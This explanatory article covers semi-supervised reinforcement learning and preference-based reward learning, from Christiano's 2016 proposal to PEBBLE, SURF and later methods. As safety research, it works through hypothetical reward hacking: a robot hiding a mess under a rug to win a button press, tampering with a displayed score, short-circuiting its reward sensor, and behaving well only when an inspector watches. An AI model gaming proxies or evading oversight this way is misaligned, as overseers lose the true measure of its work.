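# Semi-supervised reinforcement learning with sparse expert rewards

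## Reinforcement learning when most rewards are missing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called the agent or the learner, learns to act by trial and error. It tries something, receives a number called the reward that scores what it did, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards later. Researchers have trained programs this way to play games and control robots. The textbook version assumes that the learner sees a reward for everything it does.

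Often nobody can supply a reward for every attempt. If the reward is an expert's judgment of a finished piece of work, the learner may produce a hundred attempts for each one the expert has time to read. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, as Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the learner sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but all of them count toward its performance.

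### A robot that cleans an office

Amodei and colleagues use a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate the problems they discuss, and it can also illustrate the basic vocabulary. The robot's *state* at each moment includes where it stands, which rooms are dirty and how much water is left in the bucket. It picks an *action*, such as mopping, moving to the next room or throwing an object away. The action leads to a new state. One such step is a *transition*, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes as $(s, a, r, s')$, for the state, the action, the reward and the next state.

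Suppose the robot earns +1 for each mess it removes and −3 for each thing it throws out that belongs to somebody. One evening's work, from leaving the charger to returning to it, is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in the episode, so removing nine messes and throwing out one person's phone gives 9 − 3 = 6. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions, typically a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return.

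Many treatments also discount future rewards, multiplying them by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if the robot takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17, which slightly favors the shorter route. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

### Two ways in which rewards change behavior

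Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The robot works through an evening, adds up the return, and then makes each action it took more probable, by an amount proportional to that return. Write $\theta$ for the adjustable parameters of the policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $G$ for the return and $\eta$ for a small step size. The update is then

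$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make action $a_t$ more likely, and $G$ only multiplies it.

Two refinements are standard. OpenAI's *Part 3*, an introductory chapter on policy optimization, points out that it makes little sense to credit an action with rewards that came before it, so practitioners replace $G$ at each step with the sum of the rewards that came afterwards. They also subtract a baseline, usually the return the robot would expect from that state anyway. Without a baseline, evenings with returns of 8, 5 and 2 would all make their actions more likely. With a baseline of 5, the multipliers become +3, 0 and −3, so the actions of the worst evening become less likely. Subtracting the baseline leaves the gradient unchanged on average and makes it less noisy. Noise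 is the main weakness of the approach because, as Stanford's course notes *Policy Gradients* explain, one episode's return is a poor estimate of how good each action in it was.

The other family of methods learns values first. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the return that the robot can expect from that state onward. Values of neighboring states constrain each other: the hallway is worth whatever the next step pays, plus the value of the place where that step leads. This is the idea behind Bellman's equation, and it gives a learning rule that works one transition at a time:

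$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta \, [\, r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \,].$$

Say the robot currently values the hallway at 4 and the kitchen at 6, and moving from the hallway to the kitchen uses 1 unit of battery charge, which counts as a reward of −1. With $\gamma = 1$, this gives a new estimate of −1 + 6 = 5 for the hallway. With $\eta = 0.5$, the robot revises its value for the hallway from 4 to 4.5. It can make this update before the evening ends because it uses its current estimate for the kitchen. Over many updates, the effect of one reward spreads backwards through all the states that lead to it.

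Values of states alone don't tell the robot what to do, so most algorithms of this kind keep a value $Q(s, a)$ for each pair of state and action. Q-learning, one of the most common, uses the same update with the best action available in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\, Q(s,a) + \eta \, [\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,].$$

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, state the conditions under which the learning algorithm finds the correct values. These include that the robot keeps trying every action in every state forever, and that it sees the reward $r$ every time. The standard theory takes the second condition for granted.

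### What a transition teaches without its reward

Delete the reward from $(s, a, r, s')$ and three items remain. How much of the learning survives depends on the method.

Missing rewards affect the policy gradient most. Its update multiplies by $G$, so an evening without a return contributes nothing unless someone estimates that return. The Bellman update loses $r$ but keeps $V(s')$, which may already hold information from other evenings. If the robot can estimate the missing reward, perhaps because it saw a similar step rewarded on an evening the expert reviewed, the update works as before.

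Model-based methods separate the two kinds of information completely. As Murphy describes them, they learn one function for how the environment responds, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and another for what it pays, $R(s, a)$, and then compute a policy from the pair. The function for the environment's response needs no rewards at all. It is also usually the bigger one. An office with 100 states and 5 actions has 500 rewards to learn and up to 50,000 transition probabilities. (Most of those probabilities are zero in any real building, since no single move takes the robot from the basement to the roof, so the true gap is smaller than 100 to 1.)

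| What the robot learns | From transitions without rewards | What it needs from rewards |
|---|---|---|
| How the office responds to actions | Everything | Nothing |
| What each action pays | Which states and actions occur | The rewards themselves |
| Values of states and actions | Which state follows which | A reward for each step, seen or estimated |
| Policy, by policy gradient | Which actions the robot took | The return of that same episode, seen or estimated |

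Every method for learning from unlabeled episodes (those whose true reward the learner does not see) uses this split in some way. The split is clearest when the reward belongs to a single step. When an expert gives one grade to a whole episode, it is unclear which steps earned it, and the second row of the table becomes a separate problem.

### Sparse rewards and sparsely observed rewards

Sparse expert rewards are easily confused with *sparse rewards*, a well-known difficulty in reinforcement learning. A task has sparse rewards when almost every step gives zero reward, so the learner gets useful feedback only on the rare occasions when it reaches a goal. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines this exactly. It represents the task as a graph whose edges are the possible transitions, then divides the number of edges that give more than the base reward (typically zero) by the total number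 of edges. Rewards are sparse if this density is above zero and far below one. If a robot earns a point only on the one transition that completes the floor, out of 500 possible transitions, the density is 0.002. The definition has no cutoff, so it ranks tasks by sparsity without classifying any particular one as sparse. The paper also argues that sparsity alone is an unreliable guide to a task's difficulty.

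That robot still sees its reward at every step, and a zero means that the step did not finish the floor. With a *sparsely observed* reward, the environment still generates rewards, which may be as detailed as a grade from 0 to 100 for every evening, but the robot doesn't see most of them. Parisi and colleagues write an unseen reward as ⊥ to distinguish it from 0, and it still counts toward the total that the learner should maximize. They also show that a learner can fail even when nearly every step gives an informative reward, because the few rewards it cannot see are the ones that matter. Hidden states are a different and much older topic, in which the robot cannot tell exactly where it is or what is behind the door.

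Sparse rewards require better exploration so that the robot finds the goal at all, whereas sparsely observed rewards require inferring the unreported scores.

Recording missing rewards as zeros confuses them with real rewards of zero, and the damage depends on why they are missing. Suppose an inspector reviews a cleaning robot's work on random evenings and the engineers enter a return of 0 for all the others. In the raw policy-gradient formula, a return of 0 multiplies the update by 0, so the robot learns nothing from the unreviewed evenings. This wastes data but does no other harm. Now suppose the inspector visits only when the robot has been working on the ground floor. Every evening spent upstairs then has a recorded return of 0, however well the robot cleaned, and a robot that learns from these records will learn to stay downstairs.

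### Labels that a model supplies

Labels for training classifiers can be scarce too, and *semi-supervised learning* trains on a small set of labeled examples together with a large set of unlabeled ones. A common technique uses *pseudo-labels*, which are labels that a model assigns and that training then treats as real. *Semi-supervised learning for marine anomaly detection on board satellites* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which a model is trained on the labeled data, labels the rest, and is trained again on the labeled data plus the pseudo-labels whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) compares several semi-supervised methods that classify about 96% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with only 4,000 labels. The main risk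 is confirmation bias, in which the model learns from its own wrong labels and then produces worse ones in the next round.

In reinforcement learning the pseudo-label is usually a reward. A *reward predictor* learns from the labeled episodes and assigns rewards to the unlabeled ones. Confirmation bias has an additional cause here, because the robot's policy determines what its evenings look like, while a classifier has no influence over which photographs it receives. A policy that trains on predicted rewards will drift toward whatever the predictor overrates, and the predictor then has to score evenings unlike the ones it learned from. This mismatch between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called *distribution shift*.

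### Counting what learning costs

*Regret* is the reward that a learner loses during learning compared with always acting optimally. If the best policy earns 10 an evening and the robot earns 4, 7, 9 and 10 on its first four evenings, its regret is 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 10. If seeing a true reward has a *query cost*, that cost is added to the regret, so four reviews at 0.5 each bring the total to 12. *Sample complexity* is how much experience an algorithm needs to reach a policy within a stated distance of the best one. The robot came within 1 of the best on its third evening. Theorems usually add that this must happen with some stated probability, because a learner can be lucky. When rewards are rare, a single count of experience doesn't show how many labels an algorithm used, so it makes sense to count episodes and labels separately. An algorithm that needs twice the episodes but a tenth of the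 reviews may be the better choice.

The time saved by labeling only some evenings depends on how long the expert takes to review each one. Suppose the robot practices for 10,000 evenings and an expert needs 30 minutes to review one, checking the drawers and asking people whether anything is missing. Reviewing every evening would take 5,000 hours, or 125 forty-hour weeks, while reviewing 1% would take 50 hours, a little over one week. The expert would then have labeled 100 evenings, and the 9,900 unlabeled evenings would contain almost two million transitions at 200 steps each. A camera that counts visible dirt could also score all 10,000 evenings with very little effort. Its count is a *proxy reward*, a signal that is easy to collect but tracks the true reward imperfectly, since a dirt count does not reflect the phone in the trash.

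Two reference runs serve as lower and upper benchmarks for a method's performance. One learns only from the 100 labeled evenings. The other, called an *oracle*, receives the true reward on all 10,000.

Methods between those two differ mainly in which rewards are missing, how episodes are chosen for labeling, and how the missing rewards are handled. Rewards may be missing for whole episodes, for single steps within an episode, or for everything recorded under some condition, such as on floors that the expert never visited. The expert, the environment, or the learner may choose which episodes get a label, or the choice may be random. If the learner chooses, it may receive a penalty for each label. A method may replace a missing reward with a prediction, a proxy, or zero, or it may leave the reward missing and use the unlabeled evenings only to teach the robot how the office works.

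## The 2016 proposal for semi-supervised reinforcement learning

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist then at UC Berkeley, set out the problem in an informal essay of 6 May 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he coauthored with Amodei and others, appeared the next month and says that its discussion of the problem draws heavily on the essay. The paper treats the problem as part of scalable oversight, its term for keeping a system's behavior safe when checking the true objective takes too much time or effort to do often. The designers of the office robot would like it to maximize how happy the user would be after examining the result for a few hours. During training they must rely on weaker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt shows on the floor.

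### What the learner sees and what counts

Every episode counts toward the learner's performance, labeled or not, so the learner can't score well by doing well only in labeled episodes. Suppose the robot can recognize the inspector and earns 10 on each of the 100 evenings she reviews, but 2 on each of the other 9,900. Its average is 10 over the reviewed evenings but 2.08 over all of them.

In the random version of the problem, the robot gets labels for randomly chosen episodes, so the reviewed evenings are a fair sample of what it currently does. In the active version, the robot requests labels where it expects them to be most useful. If it can already predict the grade for ordinary vacuuming, it can save its requests for the evening when it had to decide what to do with a pile of papers. Amodei and colleagues find the active version more interesting, and they want the learner to use few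 label requests and little total training time. They also allow for mixtures of the two versions.

The baseline for either version is an ordinary algorithm that learns only from the labeled episodes. It works, but very slowly. The goal is to come close to the speed and robustness of the oracle.

Christiano measures the trade-off by the cost $N + 1000F$, where $N$ is the number of episodes and $F$ is the number of those with labels. An episode costs 1, and seeing its reward costs another 1,000. Suppose an ordinary algorithm needs 1,000 labeled episodes to learn a task, and a semi-supervised one reaches the same policy with 10,000 episodes and 100 labels:

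| Run | Episodes $N$ | Labels $F$ | Cost $N + 1000F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm, every episode labeled | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Baseline, random 1% labeled, rest discarded | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Learner that also uses unlabeled episodes | 10,000 | 100 | 110,000 |

The baseline costs more than labeling everything because it still needs 1,000 labels and runs 100,000 episodes to collect them. The third run costs about one-ninth as much as the first, although it takes ten times as many episodes.

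How much this saves depends on how many episodes a label counts as. If a label counts as 10 episodes instead of 1,000, the first and third runs both use the equivalent of 11,000 episodes. If a review takes 30 minutes, counting a label as 1,000 episodes makes each episode equivalent to 1.8 seconds of the expert's time. That may be reasonable for a simulated robot, but it is far too low for a physical one that needs an evening per episode.

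### Four ways to use an unlabeled episode

Amodei and colleagues suggest four approaches, which differ in what they take from an episode without a reward.

*Supervised reward learning* uses a reward predictor, which can score either single steps or whole episodes. Its estimates should get less weight than observed rewards because they are less certain. If the predictor gives an unlabeled evening 8, the policy-gradient baseline is 5 and the weight is 0.5, the multiplier in the policy update is 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 1.5, compared with 3 for a reviewed evening with the same score. The unlabeled evening supplies the states and actions for this update but doesn't improve the predictor.

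Amodei and colleagues think this approach may be very feasible because many algorithms already fit estimators similar to a reward predictor, especially policy-gradient methods with a strong baseline. The resemblance is limited because a baseline estimates the average total reward from a given state, whereas a reward predictor must distinguish a good episode from a bad one that started in the same state.

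*Semi-supervised or active reward learning* uses the unlabeled episodes to improve the predictor as well. The robot might assign them pseudo-labels, or look for salient events and request their rewards. If it picked up a phone on 40 of the 9,900 unlabeled evenings and on none of the 100 labeled ones, labeling one of those 40 would probably be more useful than labeling another evening of routine mopping.

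In *unsupervised value iteration*, the robot uses the unlabeled transitions to make its Bellman updates more accurate. In the hallway example, a move uses 1 unit of charge and the kitchen has a value of 6. Suppose the labeled evenings contain 20 attempts to move to the kitchen, all successful, so the hallway's estimated value is −1 + 6 = 5. The unlabeled evenings contain 2,000 attempts, 200 of which ended at a locked door, a state with a value of 2. Including these transitions, with the reward of −1 still taken from the labeled evenings, lowers the estimate to roughly −1 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.6.

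*Unsupervised model learning* uses the same transitions to fit a model of how the office responds to actions. With 100 states, 5 actions and 200 steps per evening, the labeled evenings provide an average of 40 transitions per state-action pair, and all 10,000 evenings provide 4,000. The robot can then use the model to evaluate plans it has never carried out.

Value iteration and model learning still need a reward for each step, so they complement a reward predictor more than they compete with one.

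### Why hiding a mess should gain nothing

Amodei and colleagues say that an important part of the problem is finding proxies that predict the reward and learning when those proxies are valid. In their example, the robot's true reward is a detailed human evaluation. The robot learns that asking a person whether the room is clean gives a useful approximation, and later that checking for visible dirt gives one that is easier to obtain. It could then learn a good cleaning policy from very few detailed evaluations.

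Christiano and his coauthors also expected a safety benefit. Suppose the user presses a button whenever the office looks clean. If the button press is the reward, sweeping a mess under the rug earns exactly as much as removing it, and it takes less time. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the reward is the detailed evaluation, and a button press is only evidence about what that evaluation would be. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tau$ for the record of what the robot did that evening, and $p$ for the button press. A robot trained on the button maximizes the expected value of $p$. A semi-supervised robot maximizes the expected value of $R$, and on an unlabeled evening it estimates this by

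$$\hat{R} = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \tau, p].$$

For example, suppose the user pressed the button on 88 of the 100 reviewed evenings. On 80 of those, the robot had put the mess in the bin, and the average grade was 9. On the other 8, it had swept the mess under the rug, and the inspector, who lifted the rug, gave an average grade of 2. A predictor that uses both the robot's actions and the button press will estimate a reward of 2 the next time the robot sweeps the mess under the rug, so the robot has no reason to hide it. A predictor that uses only the button press will estimate (80 × 9 + 8 × 2) / 88 ≈ 8.4, nearly the 9 that the robot gets for using the bin. The argument therefore depends on learning when a proxy is valid, as well as on having the proxy.

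Amodei and colleagues also suggest that this setup may encourage the agent to be open about what it does, since it has an incentive to get as much easily obtained feedback as possible on whether its decisions will earn a high true reward. For example, a robot that shows the user the inside of a cupboard gets a more informative button press. This claim is weaker than the one about the rug. If training rewards the robot only for the current evening's return, better feedback helps it only when it can still act on it, for instance by going back to finish the cupboard.

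### Conditions for the rug argument

The rug argument holds only if the inspector's reviews are reliable. If the inspector never lifts the rug, an evening when the mess was hidden under it also gets a 9 on review, and the predictor learns that hiding a mess is as good as removing it. More labels from the same inspector would only make the predictor more confident in this mistake.

The labeled episodes must also include the bad behavior. If the inspector never reviewed an evening when the robot hid messes under the rug, the predictor has been trained only on button presses followed by high grades, and it will probably overrate such evenings. With 1% of evenings labeled at random, there is only a 10% chance that the inspector reviews at least one of the first 10 evenings when the robot uses the trick. After 300 such evenings the chance is 95%. Random labels therefore tend to expose a repeated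 trick eventually, which may be good enough for hidden dirt but not for irreversible damage. Active labels could miss the trick for longer, because a robot that requests labels only where its predictor is uncertain won't request one for a rug evening that the predictor confidently scores at 9.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a formal version of the first condition. In its model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, which differ in some "corrupt" states. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, where the water short-circuits its reward sensor.

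They compare an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward. They prove that in some environments both agents have a long-run average regret of $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 10 such states, the regret is 0.9 per step, and the maximum is 1. This happens because an ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the observed reward in the shower is perfect, the agent cannot learn from any other state that this reward is wrong. This is a worst-case result about specially constructed environments, but it shows that treating a signal as evidence does not by itself protect the learner.

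Semi-supervised reinforcement learning can help because a person can evaluate a state that the robot is not currently in. For example, the robot can ask someone in the kitchen how good showering is. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each state's reward either from at least one place known to be free of corruption or from more than $2q$ places, where $q$ is the largest number of places that can be corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer. With $q = 1$, the agent can't tell which of two conflicting reports is correct, but three reports are always enough because at least two are correct and agree. Everitt and colleagues consider the first condition realistic for semi-supervised reinforcement learning, since the robot could receive its evaluations back in the lab. The average regret of the agent that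 treats rewards as evidence then shrinks to zero.

The theorem covers faulty sensors. It assumes that evaluations received in the lab are correct, and Everitt and colleagues note that mistakes by the supervisor probably need a different analysis. It also offers no reassurance about scarce labels, since the agent in their model may receive an evaluation at every step, and the proof has it wander at random until it has seen the reward of every state from every place. The resulting bound on the expected learning time is

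$$4 D\, |A|^{2D}\, |S|^3,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $D$ is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect. For an office with 100 states, 5 actions and $D = 10$, this comes to about $4 \times 10^{21}$ steps. A less crude method of exploration could be much faster, but the theorem only guarantees that learning takes finite time.

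### Its role in ALBA

Christiano wanted semi-supervised reinforcement learning as one component of ALBA, a proposed scheme for training capable agents whose goals match those of a human expert. Christiano (2017) describes ALBA in slides as a way to bootstrap reward functions. The expert first trains a weak agent by giving feedback on its behavior or providing examples for it to imitate. The expert and the agent then work together, taking longer over each decision, to make better decisions than the expert could alone. They use their joint judgment to train the next agent, and the process repeats.

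Each judgment may therefore require many calls to the previous agent as well as the expert's own time. If one evaluation takes 100 calls and there are 10,000 training episodes, evaluating all of them takes a million calls, while evaluating 1% takes 10,000. Semi-supervised learning would make evaluating 1% sufficient.

Christiano lists semi-supervised reinforcement learning among several unsolved problems. The expert must also be able to train a weaker agent, the learning must be robust, and the expert and agent together must outperform what came before. The premises of the rug argument belong partly to these other problems. ALBA relies on the collaboration between expert and agent to produce a judgment worth learning from, and semi-supervised reinforcement learning only reduces how often that judgment is needed.

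### The proposed experiments

Amodei and colleagues propose starting with simple control tasks such as cartpole, in which a program moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. The learner would see the reward on a random 10% of episodes, to test whether it could learn nearly as quickly as with rewards on every episode. They think success is quite likely because the reward structure is simple. For the same reason, success would be little evidence that the approach works on tasks where a good outcome is hard to recognize.

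The next example is Atari video games. An agent should be able to learn these from a small number of direct reward signals, because the screen displays the score and the agent can learn to read it. The active version could need even fewer signals. In Space Invaders, the agent might request the reward only on frames where an enemy ship blows up, then do the same for a bigger ship, and infer most of the scoring system from a few requests. Amodei and colleagues suggest that this might work even without a displayed score.

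Several variations would test the safety argument more directly. In one, the agent can change the displayed score without changing the real one. An agent that takes the display as its reward should learn to tamper with it, whereas a semi-supervised agent that has seen the true reward on a few tampered episodes should learn that a tampered display is uninformative. Since the game keeps the real score throughout, researchers could measure how much reward the agent lost by tampering. In other variations, the agent must pause the game to see its score, or must learn progressively rougher proxies, such as which sounds accompany points. The last stage would use tasks with much more complex rewards, such as robot locomotion or industrial control, with a person supplying the few labels.

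No one seems to have published a run of the 10% cartpole experiment or the tampering experiment in the form proposed, although later work with a few expert reviews and many easily obtained scores is relevant to the rug argument. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, December 2016) used the proposal's name for a related problem, in which the reward is available in some settings and missing in others. The closest early work to the Atari proposal was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without access to the reward function, using human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. That feedback consisted of comparisons between short clips of behavior, so the experiments did not test whether an agent can learn from a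 handful of true scores.

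## Learning a reward predictor from a few human comparisons

Christiano and colleagues had people watch two clips of an agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people gave them more consistently. Most viewers can tell which of two simulated robots got further, but few could assign a score to a short clip of one hopping. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average.

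Unlike the learner in the 2016 proposal, this agent trains only on predicted rewards, even for behavior a person has judged. The human comparisons serve only to fit the predictor.

### The loop

Five steps run side by side:

1. The agent acts according to its current policy, and the program cuts short clips out of the recording.
2. A person watches two clips and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The program discards the pairs that the person can't judge.
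3. The program fits the reward predictor, a neural network that assigns a reward to each single step, to the answers collected so far.
4. A policy-gradient algorithm updates the policy to increase the sum of predicted rewards. It uses every step the agent takes, including the great majority that nobody watched.
5. The program chooses the next clips to show. It keeps three predictors, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers, draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and sends the person the pairs on which the three disagree most.

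The last step makes this an active version of the problem.

### From two clip scores to a probability

The predictor outputs rewards and the person outputs a choice, so fitting one to the other requires a formula that connects them. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the steps of the two clips. Christiano and his coauthors used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

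$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}.$$

With scores of 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Comparisons therefore can't determine the overall level of the rewards, and the program rescales the predictor's output to a fixed mean and spread before the agent trains on it.

Fitting minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's answer. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked clip 1 and 1.31 if they picked clip 2. Picking clip 1, the more probable answer, pushes the two scores further apart with a strength of 0.27 (1 − 0.73), while picking clip 2 pushes them the other way with a strength of 0.73. Because a clip's score is the sum of its steps' rewards, each push falls equally on all the steps. Only many comparisons can show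 which steps mattered, as the model gradually gives higher reward to whatever keeps appearing in the preferred clips.

People also press the wrong key, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71. The adjustment matters more when the two scores are far apart. If the scores are 10 and 0 and the person picks the second clip by accident, the loss is about 10 without the adjustment and about 3 with it. Without the adjustment, a few such mistakes could distort the whole predictor.

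### Results with 700 and 5,500 comparisons

The experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, and seven Atari games. The researchers removed other clues about the reward. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens, which Amodei and colleagues had expected an agent to learn to read. They also hid the ends of episodes, because a robot whose episode stops when it falls can learn that falling is bad without human feedback.

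"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared agents trained on human answers with an oracle and with agents that learned from a simulated teacher, a program that always prefers the clip that earned more true reward.

With 700 labels, agents on the robotics tasks nearly matched the oracle, though training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels they did slightly better than the oracle, perhaps because the predictor also rewards behavior that usually comes just before a reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human answers were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to favor robots that were standing upright.

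The Atari games were harder. People made 5,500 comparisons per game, each between two clips of 25 steps, so they saw 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of the 50 million that the agent played. (In the abstract for the conference proceedings, Christiano and colleagues give the share as about 0.1%.) In Beam Rider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 simulated labels came close to the oracle or matched it. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on simulated labels improved a great deal but never caught up with the oracle. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels often did about as well as those trained on roughly 3,300 perfect simulated ones. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human labels beat the oracle because people gave credit for any progress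 toward passing a car.

These human results are thinner than the simulated ones. Each human curve is a single run, while the others average three or five.

The method is meant to teach tasks for which nobody has written a reward function. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the researchers taught the one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit. That conclusion holds when people can answer in a few seconds. At 30 minutes per review, the time assumed for the inspector in the office example, 5,500 labels would take 2,750 hours.

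### Labels gathered only at the start

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. In the most instructive of these ablations, they collected all the labels at the beginning, from the agent's early behavior, and the agent performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots forever.

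The explanation is distribution shift. An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so its clips show many lost points and hardly any won ones. People comparing these clips can teach the predictor that losing a point is bad, but they have almost no chance to teach it that winning one is good. If the predictor gives −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else, an endless rally earns 0, the best possible score, while a 21–5 win earns −5. Under the true reward, the rally earns 0 and the win earns 16. The policy has moved to a kind of play missing from the predictor's training data, where the predicted rewards are wrong.

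More labels from the same early period would mostly show more missed balls. The labels have to keep coming while the policy changes. In the full method for robotics, a quarter of the labels came from the untrained policy and the rest arrived at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{2 \times 10^6}{T + 2 \times 10^6},$$

where $T$ is the number of frames so far. The rate falls to half after 2 million frames and to a quarter after 6 million. On Atari, the program also fitted the predictor only to the latest 3,000 answers, so that old clips would not outweigh new ones. A steady supply of labels reduces the problem without removing it, since a policy that optimizes any learned predictor hard enough will still find its errors.

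In other ablations, choosing clips by disagreement (step 5 of the loop) performed worse on some tasks than choosing them at random. On the robotics tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips. Training the predictor on each clip's true total reward instead of on comparisons also worked much worse, probably because rewards vary so much in size that they are hard to predict. In Atari, where the researchers reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither comparisons nor total rewards worked consistently better.

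### Reusing old experience and labeling it automatically

The policy-gradient algorithms in the 2017 experiments discard experience after learning from it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead stores every transition and recalculates the predicted rewards of all stored transitions each time the predictor changes. A comparison made late in training therefore also corrects the rewards of transitions from the first minutes. The policy learns from the stored transitions with soft actor-critic, which uses a form of the Bellman update and can reuse old transitions.

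PEBBLE also changes the start of training. An untrained agent flails, and a person who has to compare two clips of flailing can't say much. So the agent first explores for 10,000 steps without any labels, earning an artificial reward of

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert,$$

where $s^{k}$ is the $k$-th closest state among those it has already visited. The reward is high in places unlike anything the agent has seen, which gives the teacher more varied behavior to compare.

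With 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher, PEBBLE matched its oracle on three locomotion tasks. A modernized version of the 2017 method did not match its own oracle with either 1,400 or 2,100 answers. On the hardest task, a walking four-legged robot, recalculating the stored rewards gave a large improvement and the early exploration added more. The researchers also taught a backflip by answering 50 comparisons themselves, while the 2017 experiment had used 900. Nobody measured the quality of the two backflips on a common scale, so the 18-fold difference is only suggestive. In another demonstration, a simulated walker that had earned the maximum score under the benchmark's hand-written reward while using only one leg learned to use both after 200 human comparisons.

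Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, added pseudo-labels to PEBBLE. The agent's storage contains a practically unlimited supply of clip pairs that nobody has compared. SURF uses the current predictor to label such pairs, and keeps a pseudo-label only if its predicted probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a condition on the difference between the scores:

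$$S_1 - S_2 > \ln \frac{\tau}{1 - \tau}.$$

For $\tau = 0.99$, the difference between a pair's two scores must exceed 4.6, and for $\tau = 0.999$ it must exceed 6.9. A pair with scores 7 and 2 gets a pseudo-label only at the lower threshold, and a pair with scores 2 and 1 gets none at either. Performance dropped when the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.95.

The predictor can learn from answers it already gives with 99% confidence partly because of SURF's other technique, temporal cropping. SURF cuts a shorter piece out of each clip and keeps the same label, whether human or pseudo, on the assumption that the preference still holds. It computes the pseudo-label from the full clips but trains on the cropped ones, where the predictor may be much less confident. Pseudo-labels also helped without cropping, and Park and colleagues attribute this to the labels pushing the predictor toward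 confident answers in general.

On a simulated window-opening task with a robot arm, SURF matched the oracle with 400 labels, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. On a walking task, SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest when labels were scarcest, at 50 and 100 comparisons. The threshold removes doubtful pseudo-labels but keeps wrong ones when the predictor is confident in them. A predictor that had learned only about lost points in Pong would probably produce pseudo-labels with the same gap. SURF avoids the worst of this problem because the teacher keeps providing new answers during training. Researchers have since applied pseudo-labels to reward models for language models, where the teacher is much more expensive.

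### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has reduced the number of labels further, but counts from different papers aren't directly comparable because tasks, budgets and teachers differ. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) reports the largest reduction. In its method, ROVED, a small vision-language model labels most of the comparisons, and only the uncertain pairs go to the expensive teacher. On most tasks ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many teacher labels, and it beat SURF at equal budgets. A version that transfers knowledge between tasks needed 2,500 labels, compared with 25,000 for PEBBLE.

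*Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from a rough hand-written reward and uses comparisons to improve it. Five volunteers made 400 comparisons for the window-opening task, at 20 per 10,000 steps. The method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, which struggled with so few comparisons. But the interface showed each clip's total reward above the animation as a soft reference, so the volunteers' answers were probably closer to a simulated teacher's than unaided human judgments would be.

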